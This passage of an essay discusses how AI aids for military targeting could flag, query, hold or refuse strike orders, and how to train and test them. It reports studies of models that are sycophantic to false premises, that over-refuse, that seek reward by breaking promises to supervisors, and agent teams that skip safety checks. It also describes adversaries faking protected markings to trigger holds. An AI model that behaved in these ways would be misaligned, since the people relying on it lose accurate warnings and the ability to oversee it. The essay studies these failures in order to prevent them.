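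Logged overrides could also make commanders behave worse. To protect themselves, some might obey every challenge and abandon correct strikes. Others might ask for the warnings to be switched off because they would rather not know. The law gives some protection against switching them off. The Asser Institute's argument about badly configured systems would cover a commander who did so, and Woodcock and Dorsey argue that legality depends on what a commander should have known as well as what they knew. They cite a former analyst who said that targets were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years and that leaders accepted that this was not happening. In practice the risk of punishment may be small, since Kumar found that the Defense Department had disciplined people in only a few such cases.

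### The case for a hold, premise by premise

Nobody can undo a strike, which is a reason to let an aid block an order, but only when the target will still be there afterwards and is not about to hurt anyone. A false challenge to a strike on a building usually causes a delay, whereas a missed error can kill everyone inside. Failing to strike can also be irreversible. If an air-defence crew holds fire on a real missile, their own ship may sink. Even a fixed target can do harm during a delay, since a rocket crew could fire another salvo in a 30-minute hold. The argument for blocking therefore applies to many planned strikes on buildings but very few shots in air defence.

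The second premise is that people ignore flags. The reports about Minab suggest that commanders can disregard a general warning when they are in a hurry. But operators are often right to ignore flags. If the aid had blocked all 54 orders it challenged in the 1,000-order example, each mistaken challenge would have delayed or prevented a strike.

An aid should need better evidence to hold an order than to flag it. It would keep most of the benefit if it held only the six or so orders that also failed a second, independent check, and flagged or queried the rest.

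Third, having a second person release held orders is a small burden when there is time to find one, though this depends heavily on how many orders the aid holds. If each release took, for illustration, ten minutes, holding 54 orders in every 1,000 would take nine hours of review, and holding six would take one hour. On the first day of the war with Iran, nine hours of a qualified reviewer's time would have been hard to find, but one hour would not have been.

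The second person must also be able to disagree. US commands already have military lawyers who check targets, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old Defense Intelligence Agency label would not have found the error at Minab. If the releasing officer sees only the same folder, the hold adds ten minutes and another signature but no new evidence. A junior officer may also be unwilling to overrule a general. The releasing officer should therefore see the evidence behind the challenge, be able to order a new image, and not report to the person who gave the order.

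Refusal also assumes that no authorised person could have a good enough reason to go ahead, which is hard to defend for mistaken orders. A mistaken order is by definition one that the operator would withdraw on learning the facts, so showing the facts to the operator and a second officer should normally be enough. If both see the evidence and still want to strike, they may have information that the aid lacks. The no-strike entry could be on the wrong building, or enemy troops could have moved into the clinic and used it for attacks, in which case it may have lost its legal protection after a warning.

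People who defend human authority object more broadly that a program should not make the final decision, because commanders answer to courts, governments and voters and a program does not. One reply is that a hold leaves the final decision with people and only changes how many of them must agree. Another is that organisations already limit what one person may do alone. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment, for example, and no one thinks this puts its software in charge. Neither reply works for a refusal, because no one can override it.

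A different problem arises when a commander knows what is in the building and wants to destroy it unlawfully. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and some people would give software the same duty, which would require the aid to judge the commander's intentions and the law as well as point out a fact. A hold would at least bring in a second person, who does have a legal duty to refuse such an order.

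### When the enemy wants the aid to object

An enemy who knows what makes the aid block an order can try to trigger a block. Troops could paint playground markings beside a missile store, add a false school to a public map or broadcast a civilian aircraft's code. Misusing protected signs can be a war crime, but some forces would do it anyway. Suppose an enemy marks 100 launchers as schools, the aid holds every strike, and 30 launchers escape before anyone releases the hold. Had the aid refused the orders instead, all 100 would have survived unless the operators had another way to strike them.

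It makes more sense to require evidence that is hard to fake than to remove holds, because removing them would also remove the protection of real schools. Anyone can change a map in an afternoon, but it is difficult to forge eight years of satellite images showing children arriving in the morning, or to plant old school records in several independent places. An aid could also look for unusual clusters, such as 40 schools appearing on a map in the same week, and send those cases to an analyst together.

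The Gettysburg's safeguard against firing at an aircraft that returns a valid encrypted IFF reply shows that strong evidence can justify an automatic block. Suppose that 98 of every 100 friendly jets reply correctly, that only one hostile contact in 100,000 imitates the reply, and that friend and foe are equally likely before the check. A correct reply then makes it about 99.999 per cent certain that the aircraft is friendly. These numbers are illustrative, and they might not hold if the enemy had captured an IFF set. But a correct encrypted reply is much stronger evidence than a school marker on a public map, and the check is fast enough for air defence.

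### A near-blocking alert in medicine

No published trial has tested holds on real strike orders, but a hospital trial reported by Brian Strom and colleagues in 2010 shows what can happen when a warning becomes close to a block. They randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres into two groups. In one group, an alert almost completely blocked attempts to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The other group followed usual practice.

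Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57 per cent) and in 20 of 148 cases in the other group (13.5 per cent). The near-block therefore changed roughly 85 more orders than usual practice would have in the same 194 cases.

The researchers stopped the trial early, after four patients in the blocked group had received treatment late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it is unclear whether four delays in 194 alerts were acceptable. Many of the 85 changed prescriptions might never have harmed anyone, whereas the delays affected patients who needed the drug.

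This supports the claim that people respond more to a block than to ordinary safeguards, but also the objection that blocking can hurt people even when the rule behind it is medically sound. And 43 per cent of the alerts still failed to produce the desired response, so we shouldn't assume that a hold will stop nearly every mistake. If a hold stopped only 57 per cent of mistaken strikes, instead of the 90 per cent assumed in the earlier example, the doubt needed to justify it would rise from about 7 to 11 per cent.

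A hospital can also see what happened to its patients and stop a rule that is doing harm. Strom and colleagues did so after four cases. A military headquarters may not find out for months whether a strike the aid held was correct, so harmful holds could continue for much longer.

### A system that takes over from fighter pilots

Military aviation has accepted a much stronger intervention. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the system rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

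Its developers' first priority was that the system do no harm, followed by staying out of the pilot's way and then preventing collisions. It therefore waits to intervene until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. This keeps false interventions rare, so pilots have little reason to switch the system off. They can also override it.

A targeting aid could adopt the same order of priorities, but the fighter system has an easier task in several ways. Mountains do not move and are not disguised. No pilot wants to hit one, so there is no dispute about the goal. A needless pull-up normally wastes a few seconds, whereas a needless hold can lose the target. Waiting until the last moment also works only because the aircraft can pull up without help. If an aid held a strike only seconds before launch, the second officer would have no time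 to look at the evidence.

The case for automatic intervention is strongest when the danger is easy to measure and the operator certainly does not want the result. A shot at an aircraft that is sending a valid friendly reply nearly meets both conditions. A person needs to review a strike on a building that one map calls a school, because that case does not come close to meeting them.

### Machines designed to reject commands

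For almost 20 years, roboticists have been building machines that decline orders. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech proposed the best-known military version, the "ethical governor", in 2007. Before a robot's weapon can fire, the governor checks the proposed shot against rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if its orders require it and no rule forbids it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the site was protected.

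Arkin designed the governor for autonomous weapons, but the same rules could check an operator's order. However, the governor applies those rules to whatever is in the database, even if it is wrong. At Minab, the file reportedly listed a military building, so a governor using that file would have approved the strike. The governor reliably enforces known prohibitions, so it is more useful for stopping forbidden orders than mistaken ones.

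Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz addressed the problem of mistakes more directly in 2015. Their robot ran five checks on a command, including whether it was able to carry the command out, whether the speaker had the authority to give it, and whether obeying would break a rule. In a demonstration, a person told a small robot on a table to keep walking towards the edge. The robot refused, saying there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked on.

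That exchange works like a hold that new evidence can release. The robot gives its reason, and the person supplies a fact it lacked. However, the robot took the promise on trust. An aid that released a hold as soon as an officer typed "confirmed military" would offer little protection, since a mistaken officer would type it sincerely. The aid should ask for evidence that someone else can check, such as the time and source of an image.

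In 2018, Alexandra Coman and David Aha gave a general account of such machines, which they called "rebel agents". A rebel agent can oppose the goals or plans people assign it, for reasons including safety, ethics and doing the task correctly. Coman and Aha also considered the risks, including that an agent might justify its opposition with a deceptive story. That risk is serious for a targeting aid, because an operator who catches it exaggerating once may disregard its later warnings.

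Reuth Mirsky calls the ability to hold or refuse an order "intelligent disobedience", a term from the training of guide dogs. A guide dog would be useless if it stopped at every kerb, so it normally goes where its owner directs, but it will not step into the path of a car that the owner cannot see. In a 2025 paper, Mirsky argued that AI teammates should be able to disobey in a similar way, to a degree that depends on how much independence they have. The dog is a good model of an aid that has information the operator lacks. But the dog's owner would rather stay put than cross unsafely, and can find out within seconds whether the dog was right.

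These proposals show that engineers can build a machine that declines a command and explains why. The demonstrations are small, and their designers knew in advance which commands the machine should reject, so the results do not indicate how often it would be right in a war.

### A supplier's limits are not a refusal in action

In 2026, during contract negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow two categories of use for Claude, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. People sometimes describe the dispute as an AI refusing military orders, but the refusal came from the company, which made no judgement about any particular target.

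Contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would not have protected the school in Minab, because the strike was not surveillance and people approved it. A company could supply an aid that held an order until somebody had looked at a new image, even if its contract set no limits.

An advantage of a contract limit is that both sides know about it before any operation, so the customer can accept it, argue about it or find another supplier. The Pentagon chose to drop Claude, and Woodcock and Dorsey report that Maven has also incorporated Grok, a model from xAI. Such limits therefore constrain a government only as far as it needs that supplier.

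A refusal during an operation would be much more disruptive if the commander did not expect it. If a developer had secretly trained a model to decline certain strikes, crews might discover this with aircraft already in the air, and they would not know whether the software had found a mistake, applied a company policy or broken down. Commanders should know in advance what the aid can block, and the aid should show the rule and evidence behind each block. The military, not the supplier, should have the power to release a hold, because the supplier's staff have neither the intelligence on the target nor the legal duty to verify it.

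### Matching the response to the time and the evidence

Time and evidence together suggest a division like the one below.

| Response | Time available | Strength of evidence | Who can release the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Seconds are enough | Weak or moderate, such as an old file or a missing IFF reply | Nobody needs to; the order proceeds |
| Query | Enough to read and answer, usually minutes | A specific doubt that an answer could settle, such as a school on one map | The operator, by answering |
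| Hold | Enough for a second person to examine the evidence, with a target that will stay and poses no immediate threat | Strong, such as two independent sources or a match with an accurate no-strike entry | A second authorised person who sees the evidence, or new evidence that settles the doubt |
| Refusal | Any, because nobody has to respond | Nearly conclusive and hard to fake, such as a valid encrypted friendly reply | Nobody through the aid; commanders can change the rule only beforehand |

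An aid can change its response as it gets more information. In the clinic case, asking the officer which building they meant would normally be enough. If the officer insisted on the clinic, the aid would have both a match with the no-strike list and an answer that contradicted the target's file. It should then hold the order and send both facts to a second officer.

Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody responds. For a planned strike, the order should stay on hold until somebody does, because silence from a busy headquarters does not show that the building is the right target. In air defence, the shot has to go ahead by default. If the aid briefly delays it to show the captain a crew member's objection, the delay should expire after a few seconds, so that a distracted captain does not lose the ship.

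## How to train an aid to challenge the right orders

Developers can write fixed rules for when a targeting aid should challenge an order, or they can train the aid on examples. "Query any target whose newest image is more than five years old" is a fixed rule. Commanders can read it before an operation and know what will trigger it, a developer can change it in minutes, and the software applies it whatever an operator says. But the rule depends only on the image's date, so it treats a school the same as a bunker.

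Training works better for evidence that nobody can list in advance, such as an embassy's address in a report about something else. A trained aid can also learn that an image's age doesn't matter when there is a new patrol report. However, nobody can read the rules it learns, and a small change in wording may change its response.

Fixed rules should therefore cover facts that need little interpretation, such as a match with a no-strike entry, and the trained part of the aid should not be able to cancel the challenges these rules trigger. For a weaker rule, like the one about old images, the trained part could reduce a query to a flag when newer reports confirm the target.

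### Agreeing with a false premise

An order to strike "the barracks on Mill Road" contains the premise that the building is a barracks. Language models often go along with a user's false premise even when they have the information to reject it, a fault known as sycophancy.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Five models could match the names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for text that treated the two names as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94 per cent of the requests and gave the right reason.

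More recent models still miss many false premises. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. One was for a book in large type, but the available data did not include type size. On average the models noticed 51.5 per cent of the flaws, and the best model noticed 60 per cent. Once they had noticed a flaw, most could explain it and respond sensibly. They did worst when the request left out something essential, as an order would if it named a street but not a building.

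An aid can be useful without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) notes that a model that detects a false premise but then answers wrongly has at least warned the user. GPT-5 detected only 36 per cent of the false premises in the study's news questions.

Models that read images have the same weakness. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), users suggested wrong answers to questions about pictures, including clocks and pathology slides. GPT-5.4-Mini went along with the wrong answers about 44 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 40 and 52 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash between 17 and 24 per cent. An officer who describes a school as a barracks could mislead an aid in the same way, even if the image shows a playground.

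Making a model less likely to change its answer does not solve the problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models by adding a claim to factual questions and attributing it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21 per cent of the time. But Opus 5 also followed the trustworthy source only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. In half of the cases, the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

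A targeting aid should keep questioning an order when the officer merely insists, and stop when the officer cites a patrol report. It should therefore back down much more often in the second case than in the first. The gap between the two rates was 20 points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5. Telling the models that the user would never see their answer made little difference, which suggests that they give unsupported claims too much weight whether or not the user will see the answer. Training should teach an aid to look for the evidence behind a claim.

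### Refusing by topic

A model can also refuse an order because of its subject, regardless of the facts. Developers train public models to decline some requests about violence, and the models may then react to a single word. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a test of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

Every strike order involves violence, so an aid that refused orders because they were violent would refuse to strike the rocket store as readily as the clinic. In the 1,000-order example, it would stop every strike, although only five were mistaken.

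Telling a model to look for faults can produce a milder version of this problem. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading models that searched computer code for security flaws wrongly flagged 15 to 46 per cent of the sound samples. Stressing these errors helps the paper's case for specialised models. Even at the lower rate, an aid would raise about 149 false challenges in 1,000 orders.

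Developers should measure how often a model refuses valid requests together with how often it accepts mistaken ones, because a low refusal rate can hide the second fault. The small model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) refused only 0.7 per cent of answerable questions but made up answers to 69 per cent of questions with a false premise.

### Military models that refuse less

Measured refusal rates range from under 2 per cent, on questions of military law and doctrine in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), to 98 per cent. The higher rate, which FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), was for one public model on questions that US Army veterans had chosen as likely to provoke refusals. Even rare refusals can matter, because those in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious subjects, such as when forces may fire and how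 they must treat detainees.

FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a company that builds military models, argue that such a model must not refuse to answer a soldier's legitimate question. They adjusted one of their models to refuse less. An adjustment like this could also make a model stop asking useful questions, such as "Which building do you mean?"

Their results give some reason for concern that the adjustment removed the model's habit of asking. One of their test sets contained many questions that nobody could answer, including one about "the carrier" that did not identify the ship. The adjusted model answered 76 per cent of the set and never replied that it lacked the information, while Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 gave that reply to more than a tenth of the questions. This does not prove that the adjustment was responsible, because the original model refused so much of the set that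 it rarely gave that reply either.

Other research suggests that the behaviours are linked. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied two small models and found that refusing on safety grounds, admitting ignorance and asking for clarification partly rely on the same internal mechanisms. When they weakened safety refusals in one model, it named an actress for a nonexistent film role, although it had previously admitted it was unsure. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), training reduced refusals of harmless questions from 13.2 to 3.6 per cent, but it also reduced refusals of harmful ones from 59 to 17 per cent.

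Developers who adjust a military model should therefore give it the same set of mistaken orders before and after the change, and count how many it challenges each time. If the number falls, the change has removed part of the safeguard along with the refusals.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Training examples that all call for the same response can produce a model that gives that response too often. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained two models on 300 illogical requests, each paired with a clear rejection. Both models then rejected at least 99 per cent of illogical requests about cancer drugs, but one complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests and the other with only 12. The researchers considered this an acceptable balance, partly because the models explained their rejections. A targeting aid that blocked a quarter of correct orders would be unusable.

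Developers can avoid this by writing scenarios in pairs that are identical except for one decisive fact. The aid can get both right only by using that fact. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) paired requests for a factual explanation of a political event with requests to argue for a side. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals, and the model still refused most of the requests it was meant to refuse.

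*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 pairs of this kind for AI agents. In one pair, the policy allows a file transfer in one version and forbids the same transfer in the other. All 300 pairs passed automated checks, but when two people reviewed 120 of them, both fully approved only 105. Developers should therefore expect to correct or discard some of their pairs.

### One pair in full

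In this invented pair of examples, an officer gives an order on 20 May to strike a two-storey building at 14 Mill Road the next morning. The building is listed in the target file as a drone workshop, based on images from January. The aid also finds a page from a local business directory, dated 3 May. The two examples differ only in one house number on that page.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
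| Directory entry | Dialysis clinic, 14 Mill Road | Dialysis clinic, 41 Mill Road |
| Right response | Query | Proceed |
| Text on the screen | "A directory dated 3 May lists a dialysis clinic at this address. The newest image is from January. Which image or report since 3 May shows how the building is used?" | No challenge |
| Fault that the version would expose | Accepting the officer's description of the building | Reacting to the word "clinic" |

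Version A calls for a query because a single directory entry could be wrong, or an enemy could have planted it, and the officer has a night to check. In version B the clinic is down the street, so the usual estimate of harm to nearby buildings should already cover it.

Developers can teach the other responses by changing one more fact in version A. If the entry gives only "Mill Road", a flag is enough. If an image from 19 May also shows patients arriving at number 14, the aid should hold the order. If the officer replies "It's definitely a workshop", the aid should keep the query on the screen. If the officer cites a patrol report from that morning describing drone parts in every room, and the report exists, the aid should let the order proceed.

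A full training set would need many such pairs with different decisive facts, or the aid might learn only to compare house numbers.

### Penalties for both kinds of error

The table gives a penalty for each response, using the earlier values for the planned strike and the flag from the missile example. All the figures are illustrative.

| Response | Order mistaken | Order correct | Average if 10% of such orders are mistaken |
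|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Flag | 80.05 | 0.25 | 8.2 |
| Query | 50.2 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Hold | 11 | 7 | 7.4 |

If one in ten orders like version A is mistaken, a query has the lowest average penalty. Version B has the usual 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake, so letting the order proceed is best. An aid penalised only for missed errors would learn to hold every order, and one penalised only for false challenges would learn never to challenge.

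The share of mistaken orders in the training set also affects how often the aid learns to challenge. Suppose half the orders are mistaken, with each one paired with a correct order. Holding both orders brings a penalty of 18 per pair, while querying the mistaken one and passing the correct one brings a penalty of 50.2, so the aid would learn to hold everything. In a realistic set of 1,000 orders with five mistaken, holding everything brings a penalty of 7,020, while querying only the five brings 251. Developers can use pairs to teach the aid which facts matter, then a realistic mix to teach it how often to challenge.

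After training, developers need to calibrate the aid's probabilities. Suppose an aid trained on equal numbers of mistaken and correct orders gives a new order a 90 per cent chance of being mistaken, or odds of 9 to 1. In use, only 5 in every 1,000 orders are mistaken, which is odds of 5 to 995. Multiplying 9 by 5/995 gives corrected odds of about 0.045 to 1, or a 4.3 per cent chance. That is high enough for the aid to query the order, but the uncorrected figure would have seemed to justify refusing it.

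The aid should also practise taking real actions, not just answering questions about them. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash judge the unsafe actions in their pairs, it marked 59 per cent of them to be blocked. When it could choose its own next step, it took the unsafe action 98 per cent of the time. All six models in the study responded less to the decisive fact when acting than when judging. A format that made the model decide on the action before continuing narrowed the gap and raised sensitivity by 8 to 29 percentage points. A targeting aid could include a similar step just before it transmits an order.

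### Labels when the truth emerges after the strike

Labelling an invented scenario is easy because the developer decides what the targeted building is. Real orders contain details that no developer would think of, but whether an order was mistaken often becomes clear only after the strike, if at all. Investigators also concentrate on disasters, so a training set built from their findings would contain too few correct orders.

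Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, can also distort the labels. Someone who knows that children died will notice a faint playground in an old image and label the case "hold". The same person might label an equally doubtful order "proceed" if the building turned out to be full of rockets.

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, examined this problem in legal judgements of military decisions. According to Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, they gave people three hypothetical cases, one inspired by an airstrike on a stolen truck in Kunduz. Some participants read that civilians had died and others read that none had, with everything else the same. The outcome should therefore not have affected how they judged the decision.

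Developers can run the same test on the people who label their data. If two randomly chosen groups see the same file with opposite endings and choose different labels, the ending has influenced them. Better still, developers can hide the ending and show labellers only what the aid could have retrieved when the officer gave the order.

Each real case then needs two labels, one for what the target was and one for the response that the evidence justified. The first helps developers estimate how often such orders are mistaken, and they can use the second to train the aid how to respond. For Minab, the second label depends on what the aid could search. If it could search the analyst's 2019 note or the school's website, the right response would have been at least a query. If it had only the database's label for the target and the coordinates, nothing in its data would have pointed to a school,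 and training it to challenge the order anyway would teach it to challenge at random. It would need access to more records instead.

### Learning to please the grader

During training, a grader (a person or a program) scores the aid's responses. The aid may learn to predict what the grader rewards instead of learning which orders are mistaken. As long as the grader rewards the right responses, nobody can tell from the aid's responses which of these it has learned.

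Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, and others on documents saying that it rewarded finishing the task. In one test, a model could finish the task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said finishing was rewarded, and 9 per cent if they said honesty was. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

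An aid with this habit might challenge mistaken orders in every exercise, where graders reward it for doing so, but stay silent in a war if its data suggested that commanders reward speed. More scenarios may not help, because an aid that correctly predicts what graders reward will get full marks on those too. Developers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the aid, training one copy on documents that describe graders as rewarding challenges and another on documents that describe them as rewarding speed. If the two copies challenge different orders, the aid's challenges depend on what it expects graders to reward as well as on the evidence.

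### Teams of agents that check less

A large targeting system may divide its work among several AI agents, each of which may leave the checking to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, wrote programs that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

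The teams tested the finished program less often. When agents noticed that it would harm patients, they were also less likely to fix it, and some treated the problem as another agent's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for most of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

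Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on a second task (3 points), so testing an agent alone does not show how it will behave in a team. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models and deliberately set conflicting goals. Speed and checking conflict in a similar way in targeting. If one agent reads images, another searches reports and a third compares coordinates, all three may ignore the date of the newest image. One agent should therefore check the complete order just before transmission and have the authority to hold it.

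### An aid that learns from overrides

Training an aid on operators' responses can teach it to stop challenging them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the combination of this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

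An override is similar to a thumbs-down on the aid's challenge. In the 1,000-order example, suppose operators rightly override all 50 false challenges. Of the four mistaken orders the aid challenged, they cancel two and wrongly override the challenge to the other two, which makes 52 overrides in 54 challenges. An aid that treats every override as proof of a false challenge will be right 50 times and wrong twice, but it will learn to let mistaken orders like those two through. As it challenges fewer orders, it also receives fewer corrections.

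The aid should not retrain itself on overrides during a campaign. Developers can instead take a random sample of overrides, ask analysts to establish what each target was, and train the aid on the results. Operator fatigue may still be a good reason to send fewer queries, but a named person should make and record that decision so that commanders know the aid has become less sensitive.

### Teaching operators and commanders to answer

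Operators also need practice answering challenges. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and a short course that only explains how to clear a query could teach the same habit. Instructors should include challenges to both correct and mistaken orders, and tell trainees afterwards what each target was, because otherwise they cannot distinguish good overrides from lucky ones.

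A course could start with equal numbers of correct and false challenges, so that trainees see enough real mistakes to recognise them. Later sessions should use a realistic proportion, because someone who has learned to expect half of challenges to be right may lose patience when only one in 13 is. Trainees should also practise with the aid silent or disconnected, with errors planted in some of the orders, so that they keep checking for themselves.

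The most useful habit to teach trainees is answering with evidence that someone else can check, such as "patrol report, 07:40 today, drone parts in every room". These answers also give developers useful training data. Trainees need to practise answering "there is none" when they have no recent image, and instructors should never mark them down for it.

Commanders need different exercises, because they decide whether a doubt is enough to stop a strike. They should practise releasing a hold only for a good reason, and hearing an objection from a junior officer in front of the staff. In air-defence drills they should do this within seconds, with real threats mixed in among false ones. If a commander criticises an officer during an exercise for delaying a strike that turns out to be correct, the rest of the staff will learn to clear queries quickly, whatever the course has taught them.

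## How to test whether challenges prevent mistakes

Operators may override a correct challenge or give in to a false one, so a test of a targeting aid has to measure separately whether the aid detects mistakes, whether operators respond well to its challenges, and whether the challenges reduce mistaken strikes without unacceptable delay.

### What to measure

The last column of the table uses the 1,000-order example, with five mistaken orders and an aid that sends queries. The delays are also illustrative.

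| Question | Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of errors caught | Mistaken orders challenged, divided by all mistaken orders | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Detection | False challenges | Correct orders challenged, per hundred correct orders | 5 per hundred |
| Response | Overrides of right challenges | Share of challenges to mistaken orders that operators override | 2 of 4, or 50% |
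| Response | Overrides of wrong challenges | Share of challenges to correct orders that operators override | About 95% |
| Outcome | Mistaken strikes | Mistaken orders carried out, per thousand orders | 3 instead of 5 |
| Outcome | Correct strikes lost | Correct orders that a challenge stopped or made too late | 2 or 3 |
| Outcome | Time added | Typical delay, and the delay in the slowest 5% of cases | 20 seconds; 10 minutes |

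The override rates for right and wrong challenges mean little separately. Both are 100 per cent for an operator who ignores every challenge and zero for one who obeys every challenge. A perfect operator would override all of the wrong challenges and none of the right ones.

Testers should report the slowest cases as well as the typical delay, because a query that usually takes 20 seconds can occasionally hold up a strike until the target has gone. They should also count late strikes separately from those that never happened.

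### Planting errors in ordinary work

Real mistakes are too rare to show how well people catch them, so a targeting exercise can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among ordinary orders. Airport screeners rarely see real bombs, so many airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether the software had inserted one.

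In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. With about 100 images per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners reflected real differences in skill rather than chance, but only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted how well screeners did when undercover testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

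A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects somebody's job. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability grows when a test becomes k times longer:

r₂ = kr₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

If a screener's score has a reliability of 0.7 with 100 images, it would take about 170 images to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. A targeting officer who encountered five seeded errors a month would take almost three years to reach 170. If the same figures apply to targeting, testers can use seeded errors to measure how well an aid and its crews perform as a group long before they can rank individual officers fairly.

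The planted errors also have to look real. In one earlier study, baggage screeners judged about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. A targeting exercise would have this problem if every planted clinic had a file with the same creation date, because crews could learn to look for the date instead of the clinic.

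How often errors appear also affects the result, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes experiments with simulated video surveillance in which people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A crew that sees a mistake in one of every 10 orders will probably be more alert than one that sees a mistake in one of every 200.

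Testers should plant errors only in exercises or in a copy of the system that has no connection to weapons. A crew that missed a planted error in a live system could strike a real clinic, whereas a baggage screener who misses an inserted image only lets an ordinary bag through. Testers must also keep the false entries out of shared databases, where another headquarters could mistake them for real targets.

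### A trial, step by step

A trial could compare flags, queries and holds with no challenge at all, in five steps.

1. Write scenarios in matched pairs, like the two Mill Road orders, with one version mistaken and the other correct. No crew should see both. The mistakes should include wrong identities, out-of-date information, wrong locations and friends taken for foes. Developers should not see the scenarios beforehand. The main American rule for testing military AI in realistic conditions, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), already requires testers to withhold independent test data from developers.
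2. Run the aid on every order without a crew. This measures the share of errors it catches and its false challenges before any operator's skill can affect the result.
3. Randomly assign crews to four groups, which receive no challenges, flags, queries or holds. All the groups use the same aid, which picks out the same orders. In the first group it records its doubts without showing them, and the crews know that it will not warn them.
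4. Give each crew half its orders under low time pressure and half under high. Half the crews should start with each, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Delay must have consequences in the exercise, so some vehicles should drive away and some missiles should hit the ship.
5. Choose the main measures before the first session. People who do not know which group a crew was in should then settle the doubtful cases, such as whether a crew that asked for a new image and ran out of time had withdrawn its order.

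The officer who releases holds should have other work to do during the trial. If that officer sits in the next room waiting for a call, holds will be much shorter than they would be in a busy headquarters.

The trial can also show whether the aid's challenges make crews less careful. The aid will miss some seeded errors, and testers can compare how often each group catches them. If crews without challenges catch 20 per cent of these errors and crews with challenges catch only 10 per cent, the second group is probably treating the lack of a challenge as approval.

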